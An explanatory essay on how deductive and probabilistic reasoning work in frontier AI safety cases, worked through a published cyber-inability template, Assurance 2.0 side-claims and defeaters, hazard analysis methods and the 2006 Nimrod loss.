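# Deductive and Probabilistic Argument in AI Safety Cases, and What a False Premise Does to Each

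## What a safety case is and the two kinds of reasoning in it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways, aircraft and cars. Since 2024, several AI developers and public bodies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, says a case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. The top claim is the statement about safety that the whole case has to establish. The premises are the statements on which the argument relies. Evidence supports some of them, and others are assumptions.

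Most safety cases combine deductive and probabilistic reasoning. In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if all the premises are true. In a probabilistic step, the premises only make the conclusion more or less likely, and someone has to judge how likely. A false premise affects the two kinds of step differently, so a reviewer who finds one has to know which kind of step it belongs to before working out how much of the case is still supported.

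### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects the change with a new style of regulation, in which the regulator set goals and left a plant's developers and operators to work out how to meet them and to show that they had. This approach appeals for AI partly because detailed rules can fall behind the state of the art in a fast-changing industry. Other British industries adopted safety cases after disasters: offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Standards and guidelines in the car industry, aviation and healthcare also call for them.

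Safety cases have been used for sixty years, but there is little proof that the method works. Habli and colleagues favour it, but they accept that industries adopt it because it looks as though it should work, which is called face validity. They also report that a safety case can decay into paperwork that does little for safety. The official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to this risk.

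The first detailed proposals for frontier AI safety cases came in 2024. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched what an early case for a current model might look like, but said they did not claim it would be sufficient or sound. That August, AISI announced a research programme on safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind later wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks, and that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities took their definitions of a safety case from the 2024 papers.

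Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted too little of the practice behind it. In aerospace, engineers build the case while they design the aircraft, and the case rests on their design decisions. Most of the AI cases that Feakins and colleagues surveyed start from a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests turned up nothing bad, so they depend heavily on those tests.

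By the end of 2026, the large developers had committed to safety cases to different degrees. Google DeepMind (2025) undertook to write a safety case for models that reach what it calls critical capability levels, and to release such a model generally only if a corporate governance body approves the case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) covers an earlier stage, training. It says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards, and it describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case, the training team has to answer it, and each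 of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run.

These commitments are voluntary in Britain, where the practice began. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI and that AISI is not a regulator. It listed the absence of safety evidence before release as one of ten gaps. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies that build products on a frontier model could use a safety case for the model as one component of their own safety cases, but that developers do not currently supply one.

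Some people in the industry want to go further and make AI development depend on safety cases. A company would have to halt development until it convinced outside auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover (2026) opposes this plan in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues, among other things, that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would be ruling on unprincipled judgements. If he is right, the weakness lies mainly in the premises, which developers may have little reason to believe even when they lay out the argument in clear steps.

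### A running example: the cyber inability argument

Writers on AI safety cases usually distinguish four kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system is not capable of causing the harm, even without safeguards. In a control argument, the developer claims that existing safeguards would prevent the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause the harm but claims that it will consistently behave well. In a deference argument, the developer relies on another AI system, which people already have grounds to trust, to judge that the developer's system is safe.

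Inability is the simplest of these, and the best-known worked example of it is a template for cyber misuse by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Its upper part consists of three claims, which the template labels by level:

- C1.1: Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
- C2.1: The system would not give uplift to attackers who use conventional methods, in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
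- C2.2: The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

Goemans and colleagues split C1.1, the top claim for cyber risk, into C2.1 and C2.2. In a full safety case, C1.1 would be one of several branches, alongside claims about other risks such as biological weapons or loss of control. "Uplift" means that an attacker with the system's help performs like a more skilled one, as when a person with no technical training works as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.

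The split reflects what evaluators can test. Conventional attacks are familiar, so a developer can list the important combinations of attacker, method and target, and choose proxy tasks for each. Many of these tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a computer system. If the model scores below a preset threshold, the developer counts that as support for C2.1. Developers can't write such tests for kinds of attack nobody has seen, so for C2.2 Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that the developer is monitoring for new kinds, will revise the case if one appears, and can take the system offline promptly.

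Feakins and colleagues object, with some justification, that C2.2 has evidence directly beneath it and no argument in between. Monitoring and an emergency plan are reasons to think a developer would notice a novel attack and respond to it, but the claim is that there is no risk of one. The reader has to guess how the evidence supports that claim.

The template is a proof of concept. AISI notes that a full case would also need sociotechnical arguments, for example that the developer has an appropriate safety culture and properly trained staff. The central claim is also out of date for the strongest models. Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyber capability. A developer with a model like that would struggle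 to defend C2.1. The template's structure is still instructive because it is public, it is small enough to follow from top to bottom, and other researchers have tried out methods of measuring confidence on it.

People who write safety cases often draw the argument as a diagram, in one of two common notations. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that show how the evidence or lower claims support the claim above. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six building blocks (goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications) and two kinds of connector. A goal in GSN roughly corresponds to a claim in CAE, a strategy to an argument, and a solution to a piece of evidence. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read. The choice of notation doesn't affect how good the argument is.

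### Deductive argument: validity and soundness

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, so that the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. Here is a small example in the spirit of the cyber template:

1. No model that fails this set of hacking tasks can help a novice attack a power grid.
2. This model fails this set of hacking tasks.
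3. Therefore this model cannot help a novice attack a power grid.

The argument is valid, and a reader can see that without knowing anything about hacking or power grids. To be sound, it also needs true premises, and checking those requires facts about the world. Suppose line 1 is false because the tasks are more like puzzles than real intrusions, and some models that fail them are still useful to attackers. The argument is still valid, but it no longer establishes its conclusion, even partly, although the other premise is true. The conclusion may still be true, since this particular model may be harmless.

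The step from C2.1 and C2.2 up to C1.1 is deductive. It needs a side-claim, which is a premise stating the condition under which the step holds. Here the side-claim is that conventional and novel attacks together make up all the attacks that matter. Goemans and colleagues define the two kinds of attack as opposites, so they treat the side-claim as true by logic and require no evidence for it.

"Sound" also has a looser meaning in this field, which can mislead. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls a safety case sound if all its deductive steps are valid and all its probabilistic steps pass a credibility threshold set in advance. By this definition, a sound case can contain a false premise if the evidence for it looked good enough when the assessors examined it. The strict definition rules this out and is better for tracing what a false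 premise does.

### Probabilistic argument

Line 1 of the example is too sweeping for any evaluator to prove. An honest evaluator would be more likely to argue that models which failed tasks like these have seldom been useful to novices, that this model fails them, and that it is therefore probably not useful to novices either. The premises of this argument can be true and its conclusion false, but it can still be a good argument because its strength is a matter of degree.

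A valid deductive argument stays valid when premises are added, but a single new fact can greatly weaken a probabilistic argument. Suppose the evaluator learns that the model had no web browser or other tools during the tests, although attackers would give it some at once. The premises of the earlier argument are all still true, but its conclusion is now much less likely.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that AI has shifted the reasoning in safety cases away from deduction and towards statistics and generalising from cases. A classical case for an aircraft control system is mostly deductive. Its engineers work from a precise specification, break the top claim down into claims about components, and support these with design checks, test coverage and formal proofs. The reasoning shifts for large language models because their developers have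 no full specification and discover many of the models' capabilities only after training. Often there is also no agreed right answer to score a model against, so evaluators compare it with an existing system or with expert opinion.

A developer can still keep the upper part of the argument deductive, as Barrett and colleagues do using Assurance 2.0, a method designed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The assessor first weighs the evidence at the bottom of the case. If the evidence for a premise is strong enough, the assessor treats the premise as true and reasons deductively from there up. This deduction ignores the remaining doubt about the premise, so the method has a separate stage for such doubts.

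### Probability inside the claim and outside it

A probability can appear in a safety case in two ways, which readers easily confuse. It can be part of the claim, as in "the chance that this system causes more than a billion dollars of damage in a year is at most 1%", or it can be the assessor's confidence that the claim is true.

Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny. In the past, one in twenty of the forecaster's predictions of sun was wrong. If that record is a guide to the future, the forecaster can add, "and I am 95% confident in this forecast". The forecast is about the weather, while the 95% is about the forecaster's methods and reasons. This distinction holds even if the forecast itself includes a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun.

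Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that a system will be safe as a function of both quantities, *P*<sub>dss</sub> = *f*(*P*<sub>c</sub>, *P*<sub>conf</sub>), where *P*<sub>c</sub> is the probability of safety stated in the claim and *P*<sub>conf</sub> is the confidence in the argument for it. They leave *f* open. Ordinary probability theory suggests one way to fill it in. Let *p* be the highest chance of harm that the claim allows, *c* the confidence that the claim is true, and *q* the chance of harm if the claim is false. Then

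chance of harm ≤ *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *q*.

In the claim above, *p* is 1%. If confidence in the claim is 95% and harm is certain whenever the claim is false (*q* = 100%), the bound is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1, or 5.95%, about six times the figure in the claim. If *q* is only 10%, the bound is 1.45%. With *q* at 100% and confidence still at 95%, tightening the claim tenfold, to 0.1%, lowers the bound only from 5.95% to about 5.1%. Raising confidence to 99% and leaving the claim at 1% lowers it to about 2%.

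Barrett and colleagues point out that in practice there is a trade-off between the two numbers. A developer can make a very strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk, and accept lower confidence in the argument. Or the developer can make a weaker claim that sets an explicit limit on the chance of a given amount of harm, and hope to defend it with more confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby advise anyone who mainly wants to establish a probability to state it in the claim and argue for it there.

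Goemans and colleagues put no figure on "unacceptable cyber risk" in their template. The phrase involves probability, since risk combines how bad a harm is with how likely it is, but they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical threshold for frontier AI. They also wrote every claim as either true or false, and suggested that later researchers might assign probabilities to the claims and carry them up through the argument. Barrett and colleagues did this for a fragment of the template, so all their figures express confidence that a claim is true and are not part of the claim itself.

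Car makers and aviation firms can also justify a probabilistic claim by showing that they followed a standard. Standards such as ISO 26262 for electronic systems in cars and DO-178C for aircraft software specify how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for frontier AI, so each developer has to decide how much assurance is enough.

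## Breaking the safety claim into steps that follow

A top claim such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" is too broad to test directly. Safety case authors therefore break it into narrower claims, and break those down further, until someone can gather evidence for each. If they leave something out at any step, the narrower claims can all be true while the broader one is false.

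*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats the argument as a proof that runs from evidence and assumptions up to the top claim. It requires every step to be deductive, so the narrower claims (the subclaims) must entail the claim above them (the parent). If they don't, the writer of the safety case has to add a side-claim that closes the gap.

### Five kinds of step

In older safety cases, authors could give a step any shape they liked. Assurance 2.0 allows five kinds, which Bloomfield and Rushby call building blocks. Authors have fewer choices to make, and a reviewer who recognises the kind of step knows what to look for. In the cyber case the five might look like this (only the decomposition comes from the template by Goemans and colleagues, and the other examples are hypothetical):

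| Step | What the author does | Example | What has to be true for the step to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a precise one | "No uplift" becomes "novices with the system do no better on these attacks than novices with a search engine" | The precise claim captures what the vague one meant |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another | A claim about the deployed system becomes a claim about the version that evaluators tested | The two versions have the same hacking ability |
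| Decomposition | Splits a claim over a list | C1.1 becomes C2.1 (conventional attacks) and C2.2 (novel attacks) | The list is complete, and what holds for each part holds for the whole |
| Calculation | Works out one quantity from others | A limit on yearly damage comes from limits on the number of attacks and the damage per attack | The formula suits the case |
| Evidence incorporation | Ties a claim to an item of evidence | "The model solved 3 of 40 hacking tasks" rests on a test report | The report is accurate and complete |

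Authors usually need two steps to bring in a piece of evidence. The first, evidence incorporation, yields a claim about what Bloomfield and Rushby call "something measured", such as the score of 3 out of 40. The second, normally a substitution, moves from that claim to one about "something useful", for example that the model cannot help a novice attack a power grid. This second step needs a theory that connects test scores with real attacks. A developer who goes straight from the score to the useful claim leaves that theory out, so reviewers cannot question it.

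Bloomfield and Rushby have since added the exact defeater, for authors who prefer to argue by elimination. A defeater is a specific reason to think that some part of the case fails, and an exact defeater is the precise negation of the claim it targets. To use one on C2.1, the author writes "the system would give uplift to conventional attackers" and tries to refute it by ruling out every way it could be true. If the refutation succeeds, C2.1 follows. If the author can neither establish nor refute the negation, C2.1 has no support. Francis Bacon proposed using elimination to establish scientific theories in 1620. The method still depends on a complete list of the ways the system could give uplift.

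### The side-claim

Bloomfield and Rushby write the rule for a reasoning step as

(side-claim ∧ subclaims) ⊃ parent,

where ∧ means "and" and ⊃ means "implies". The implication fails only if everything on the left is true and the parent is false. An author can therefore test a step by trying to describe a situation in which the side-claim and all the subclaims are true but the parent is not. If there is such a situation, the step is not deductive.

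In the formula, the side-claim is a premise like the subclaims, so a false side-claim undermines the argument as much as a false subclaim does. Authors write it separately because it justifies the step from the subclaims to the conclusion. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of an aircraft component that engineers show to be safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. To conclude that the component is safe, they also need to assume that there are no other modes.

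Some subclaims make sense only if a side-claim holds. For instance, *x*/*y* > 3 is meaningless if *y* is zero. Rushby considered interpreting each subclaim by assuming that all the others are true, but this could make the argument circular, so he settled on assuming only those that come earlier in the same step.

For a decomposition over hazards, the side-claim is that the author has identified all the hazards and considered them singly and in combination. The parent must also be the kind of claim that is true of the whole if it is true of each part. C2.1 and C2.2 meet this condition because each rules out a source of risk entirely. If the author weakened both to "the risk is acceptable", C1.1 would no longer follow, because two acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

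### The cyber argument written twice

Suppose a developer supports C2.1 by looking at kinds of attack one at a time. A first draft might run:

1. The system gives no uplift to attackers who steal passwords by phishing.
2. The system gives no uplift to attackers who break into websites through known software flaws.
3. The system gives no uplift to attackers who spread ransomware inside a company's network.
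4. Therefore the system would not give uplift to attackers who use conventional methods, in any realistic setting (C2.1).

The first three lines suggest the fourth, since a system that is useless for three common kinds of attack is probably not much use for others. But they do not entail it. To make the step deductive, the developer adds a side-claim before the conclusion:

- Side-claim: every realistic attack by conventional methods is of one of these three kinds.

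C2.1 now follows, but the side-claim is plainly false, because attackers also flood websites with traffic until the sites fail, and bribe employees for access. The first draft had the same gap, but a reader could easily miss it because no line of the argument was false. Now that the gap shows up as a false claim, the developer has to lengthen the list or narrow C2.1.

Suppose the developer extends the list to thirty kinds of attack and shows that the system gives no uplift for any of them. An assessor still sees a 10% chance that the list omits a realistic kind, and thinks that if it does, there is a 50% chance that the system gives no uplift there either. The assessor's confidence in C2.1 is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%, whether or not the developer writes down the side-claim. If the side-claim is left out, the remaining 5% of doubt is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises.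 Stating it gives the argument a premise in which the assessor has 90% confidence, which guarantees at least 90% confidence in the conclusion. The other five points come from the chance that C2.1 is true even though the list is incomplete.

So the rewriting moves the uncertainty into a premise that people can investigate, without removing any of it. They can compare the list with records of past attacks, or ask outside experts to name a kind of attack that is missing. The developer can argue for the side-claim separately, or state it openly as an assumption.

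If a reviewer finds a missing kind of attack, C2.1 may still be true, and inferring that it is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore mark the parent claim as unsupported rather than false. C1.1 then becomes unsupported too, however good the case for C2.2 is, because the step to C1.1 needs both C2.1 and C2.2.

Authors may not know at first what the missing premise is. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a software tool could give every unfinished step a dummy side-claim, "something missing here", with no evidence supporting it. The author can then keep working, and the gap stays visible until someone fills it.

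### Where the side-claim gets its support

An everyday example by the NASA researcher Michael Holloway shows how hard it can be to justify a side-claim. Jon, a teenager, wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game, and Jon's father wants an assurance case that Tim is a safe driver. Holloway's case has four subclaims: Tim meets the legal requirements, he has not had an accident, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing currently in his life is likely to make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, find these reasonable but ask whether they are the most important topics and whether they are enough. To answer, the father would need statistics on what makes young men drive dangerously.

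Bloomfield and Rushby call such a body of knowledge a theory. They want experts to develop and review theories separately, so that someone writing a case can cite one and only has to show that it applies. Much of a case for aircraft software can consist of established theories, such as one about what a certain kind of test coverage shows. A theory for the cyber case would explain the ways an AI system can help an attacker and why there are no others.

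Bloomfield and Rushby designed the method mainly for conventional systems, such as flight controls and nuclear plants, whose developers understand almost completely how they work. When a system already exists, whoever writes the safety case has to discover why it is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this may be infeasible for a machine learning system, which lacks the structure and design that could supply reasons to think it safe. They suggest instead placing it inside a larger design in which it needs little or no trust, much as in an AI control argument. A developer who makes an inability argument for a large language model can still write deductive steps, but some of the side-claims may have very little support.

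### The dispute over deductive form

Bloomfield and Rushby allow few exceptions to their rule. In 2020 they wanted steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Safety engineers usually call probabilistic steps inductive. By 2024 they held that when subclaims only suggest the parent claim, "either the step is fallacious or there are missing subclaims". Their reason is that a gap in the argument may hide a flaw in the system.

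This style of argument is called natural language deductivism. It resembles mathematical proof, except that the premises are only "reasonable or plausible", so the conclusion is too. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the name to a 1987 book by the philosopher Trudy Govier and say that it began as a pejorative, but they adopt it "with pride".

In *Is a Theory of Argument Possible*, a chapter of that book, Govier (1987) argues against the view that every good argument is deductively valid. One of her objections is that this view leaves no room for degrees of support. In an example she takes from the philosopher David Stove, one person has observed ten flames and another has observed a million, all of them hot. Both conclude that the next flame will be hot. Neither argument is valid, so a strict deductivist has to call them equally bad.

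Assurance 2.0 largely avoids this objection because assessors still judge the strength of the evidence at the bottom of the case as a matter of degree, so a million tests can count for more than ten.

Govier's other main objection is harder to answer. Anyone can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion". Her example is "Roses are red; violets are blue; therefore Ed loves Sue". Adding "if roses are red and violets are blue, Ed loves Sue" makes it valid. A developer could do the same to the first draft above with the side-claim "if the system gives no uplift for these three kinds of attack, it gives none for any". The step would satisfy the formula, but the reviewer would not learn why the three kinds are enough. Deductive form is therefore worth little unless the side-claim gives a reason for the step, as "the list is complete" does,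 and someone can check that claim independently.

Govier also complains that deductivists misrepresent what people mean when they argue. According to *Logical Dialectics* (2002), the philosopher Leo Groarke took the opposite side in 1999, holding that supposedly inductive arguments are deductive ones with unstated assumptions. This dispute matters less for safety cases, where people write their own arguments rather than interpret other people's. In *What is Wrong with Deductivism?* (2020), Bermejo-Luque argues against deductivism but concedes that recasting an argument in deductive form just to appraise it is harmless.

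Safety engineers have usually seen safety arguments as inductive by nature. Rushby held this view in 2015, when he wrote that an assurance case "is an inductive argument" and cannot provide unequivocal proof. He pointed out that engineers have to consider everything that could go wrong but have only finite resources, and he expected each step to justify its claim strongly but not conclusively. In later work, he and Bloomfield demand more of the individual steps but still accept that the top claim is at best plausible. The two views differ on where in the argument the author should record the remaining doubt.

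Patrick Graydon, a safety researcher, thinks that making a safety argument deductive gains little. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, he describes the reasoning in most safety cases roughly like this: the engineers identified hazards adequately, and they acceptably manage all the hazards they identified, so all hazards are acceptably managed. An accident from an unidentified hazard would refute the conclusion. The engineers could make the step deductive by changing the first premise to "we have identified all hazards", but in his view this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction".

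Bloomfield and Rushby would accept that description, since a side-claim is meant to relocate the doubt. But Graydon's example also shows how relocating it can mislead readers. An auditor can check from records whether engineers carried out a hazard analysis properly, but nobody can check directly that they found every hazard. An author who simply swaps the first statement for the second has chosen a premise that is harder to support, and a busy reader may mistake the resulting valid argument for a strong one.

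The remedy is to keep both statements and use the first as evidence for the second. Bloomfield and Rushby, for example, suggest supporting a completeness side-claim with evidence that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. The uncertain step is then the inference from "they looked properly" to "they found everything". How far a reader should trust that inference depends on the method's record. Aircraft engineers have decades of experience with their methods, far more than developers of frontier AI have with theirs.

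### Checking the structure by machine

Once every step has a fixed form, software can check part of the argument. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) present machine-checked logic as a proposed remedy for the fallacies that can undermine safety cases, but acknowledge that these cases are mainly for people to read.

Bloomfield and Rushby's tool, Clarissa/ASCE, checks that the argument is connected, that it has a single top claim, and that every branch ends in something permitted, such as evidence or a declared assumption. This simple check is enough to establish validity because the steps have a strict form. But the tool does not interpret the claims, and it treats every step as sound until a user marks it as doubtful. An author could put an irrelevant claim such as "roses are red" under C2.1, attach a photograph as evidence, and the argument would still pass the check.

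Graydon shows why a stricter logic would not solve this problem. He gives a short program three premises: the Desert Bank is a bank, banks are next to rivers, and each particular bank is next to whatever banks in general are next to. The program concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. Its logic is valid, but the premises use "bank" in two senses. A cyber case could fail in the same way if "uplift" meant greater skill in the claim and time saved in the test report.

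A formal fallacy is an error in the form of an argument, while an informal fallacy depends on what the argument means. Proof checkers catch only formal fallacies. The best evidence on which kind occurs in practice is a 2006 review of three real safety arguments by William Greenwell and colleagues. According to Graydon, they found 45 fallacies, including 16 cases of using the wrong reasons, 10 of ambiguous language and 5 of leaving out key evidence. None of the seven kinds they found was strictly formal. The sample is small, but nothing in it suggests that formal fallacies are the main problem.

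More recent tools also deal with some of the meaning. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger et al., 2025) uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify argument templates. One template splits a claim about every member of a set *S* into claims about smaller sets *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>*n*</sub>. The argument is sound only if the smaller sets together cover *S* (*S* ⊆ *X*<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ *X*<sub>*n*</sub>), which is the completeness side-claim in mathematical form. Software can check this when *S* has an exact definition, as the possible states of a medical device's program do. "All realistic cyberattacks" has no such definition, so people still have to judge C2.1. Even in one of the paper's own examples, about whether a system always reaches a safe state after an alarm, two of the three subclaims are supported by expert opinion.

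In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) have the writer of an assurance case label each statement with an object, a property and an environment. A reasoning program then searches the labels for contradictions and gaps. They tried it on a case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot, and on others from aviation and nuclear power. They also used language models to fill in the labels, with limited success. Such a program could catch the mistake of testing a model without tools and then drawing a conclusion about "any realistic setting", because the two environments differ, but only if someone had recorded the lack of tools.

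When Graydon surveyed the field in 2015, it was unclear whether the benefits of such checks outweighed their drawbacks. He found twenty papers that proposed making assurance arguments formal in some way, and none offered substantial evidence of a benefit. The drawbacks he had in mind include the work of translating arguments into symbolic logic and the loss of readers, such as managers and mechanical engineers, who cannot read it. The second drawback hardly applies to Assurance 2.0, whose claims stay in ordinary language.

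Human review is not reliable either. Greenwell's two reviewers each missed fallacies that the other flagged. Nobody knew how often reviewers miss formal fallacies, so Graydon proposed an experiment in which one group of volunteers would look for both formal and informal fallacies in a safety argument, and another group would look only for informal ones. The experimenters would record how long each group took and how many formal fallacies the first group missed.

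## Searching for false premises and omitted hazards

A deductive argument with a false premise no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Inferring that it is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, like concluding that Marie is not in France because anyone in Paris is in France and she is not in Paris.

A reviewer who finds that the hacking tests in a cyber case were unrepresentative undermines the case, even without showing that the model helps attackers. The developer has to show that the system is safe, so it cannot defend the case by replying, even truthfully, that nobody has proved the model dangerous.

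If a premise in a probabilistic step turns out to be false, the conclusion loses the support that premise gave. The assessor's confidence then falls to the level that the remaining evidence justifies.

### Defeaters and the three-valued rule

Assurance 2.0 has a rule for tracing how a false claim affects the claims that depend on it. Bloomfield and Rushby assess each claim as true, unsupported or false. A parent claim counts as true only if its side-claim and all its subclaims do. If any of them is unsupported or false, the parent becomes unsupported rather than false.

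Claims usually lose their support because someone raises a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby call every defeater exploratory unless it is an exact one, which negates its claim. Exploratory defeaters call a claim into question without necessarily contradicting it, so they cannot make it false:

| Result of investigating the defeater | Claim with an exploratory defeater | Claim with an exact defeater |
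|---|---|---|
| Not settled yet | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The defeater is true | Unsupported | False |
| The defeater is false | Assessed as if the defeater were absent | True |

Barrett and colleagues provide an example in their expansion of C2.2, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. They argue in part that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline. This depends on three subclaims: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days of detection, and the system goes offline within one more day.

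The defeater is that novel attacks made without AI have sometimes gone unnoticed for many weeks. Until someone settles whether this undermines the first subclaim, that subclaim is unsupported, and so are the seven-day claim, C2.2 and the top claim C1.1. Barrett and colleagues add that any probability the assessor had already calculated for these claims is meaningless until then.

Under this rule, a vague suspicion removes support from the top claim as completely as a proven flaw does. The developer has to investigate an unsettled defeater further, but if the defeater is true, the developer has to change the argument and possibly the system. If the flaw is insignificant, the developer can instead accept it openly as a residual doubt.

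Defeaters can have their own defeaters. The developer might answer that the unnoticed attacks all happened before modern monitoring existed. If that is true and relevant, it refutes the first defeater, and the claims above regain their support. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping the exchange in the case as commentary, because later reviewers may have the same doubt.

### When the hazard is missing from the list

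Omitted hazards are especially hard to find because people can raise a defeater only against something they have thought to doubt. Checking the items on a list cannot reveal that the side-claim "the list is complete" is false. Suppose a reviewer repeats a developer's tests for thirty kinds of cyberattack and gets the same results. The results would be the same even if the developer had left out a thirty-first kind. Careful testing of the thirty is at most weak evidence that the developer drew up the list carefully.

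Hazard analysis is a more direct way to look for what is missing. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls the system, with the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives. For every command, they ask how harm could follow if the controller:

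- does not give it
- gives it when it should not
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

Finally, they look for the circumstances that could bring each of these about.

In the cyber case, one command is the developer's order to take the system offline. Managers might withhold the order to avoid losing revenue, or give it late because reports of an attack reached them slowly. They might also bring the system back before engineers had fixed the problem. A list of attack techniques would contain none of these hazards. But the analysis can be only as complete as the diagram. If the analysts forget to include a thief running a stolen copy of the model, they will not consider that the developer's order has no effect on that copy.

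A developer can also have two teams map the routes to harm independently and then compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 30 kinds of attack, the other finds 24, and 20 are on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 24, or five-sixths. If it found the same share of all the kinds that exist, there are 30 ÷ (5/6) = 36 in total. The two lists together contain 34, so about two are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. The calculation assumes that the teams miss attacks independently. Teams that have read the same research will tend to miss the same ones, which makes the estimate too low.

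Another approach is to write a counter-case, the best available argument that the system is unsafe. Its author has a reason to look for hazards that the developer would rather not find. Barrett and colleagues recommend a smaller exercise, a pre-mortem, in which the team imagines that its safety case has failed and identifies the most likely reason. In their checklist, they also encourage developers to include at least one line of attack that nobody in the literature is discussing.

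### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows how a false premise can get through review. On 2 September 2006 the reconnaissance aircraft XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in the air, and exploded. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. Haddon-Cave (2017) later summarised the findings for nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, explaining that fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

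The pipe was part of the cross-feed duct. According to SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, this duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. The duct ran close to fuel pipes through the bottom of a bay beside a fuel tank. Haddon-Cave traced the danger to poor design and modifications from the 1960s onwards.

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from *The Nimrod Review*. The work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Reduced to its skeleton, a case of this kind runs:

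1. The engineers have identified all the hazards.
2. They have assessed every identified hazard and reduced its risk to an acceptable level.
3. Therefore the aircraft is acceptably safe.

The second premise was false. The inquiry's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, records that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". BAE Systems had left Hazard H73, a fire at the cross-feed duct, both open and unclassified.

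So this hazard was on the list, and a reviewer could have found the problem by checking which entries the engineers had finished. Under the three-valued rule, H73 alone would have left the top claim unsupported, even if nobody knew how likely a fire was. The conclusion was also false, but the reviewers did not need to know that to reject the case.

They missed the gap largely because of another false premise. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, as Parallel Project Training's reprint puts it, and they came to treat the safety case as paperwork. Thirty years without a catastrophe was weaker evidence than it seemed. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a result showing that if a system has run for some time without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is only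 about 50%.

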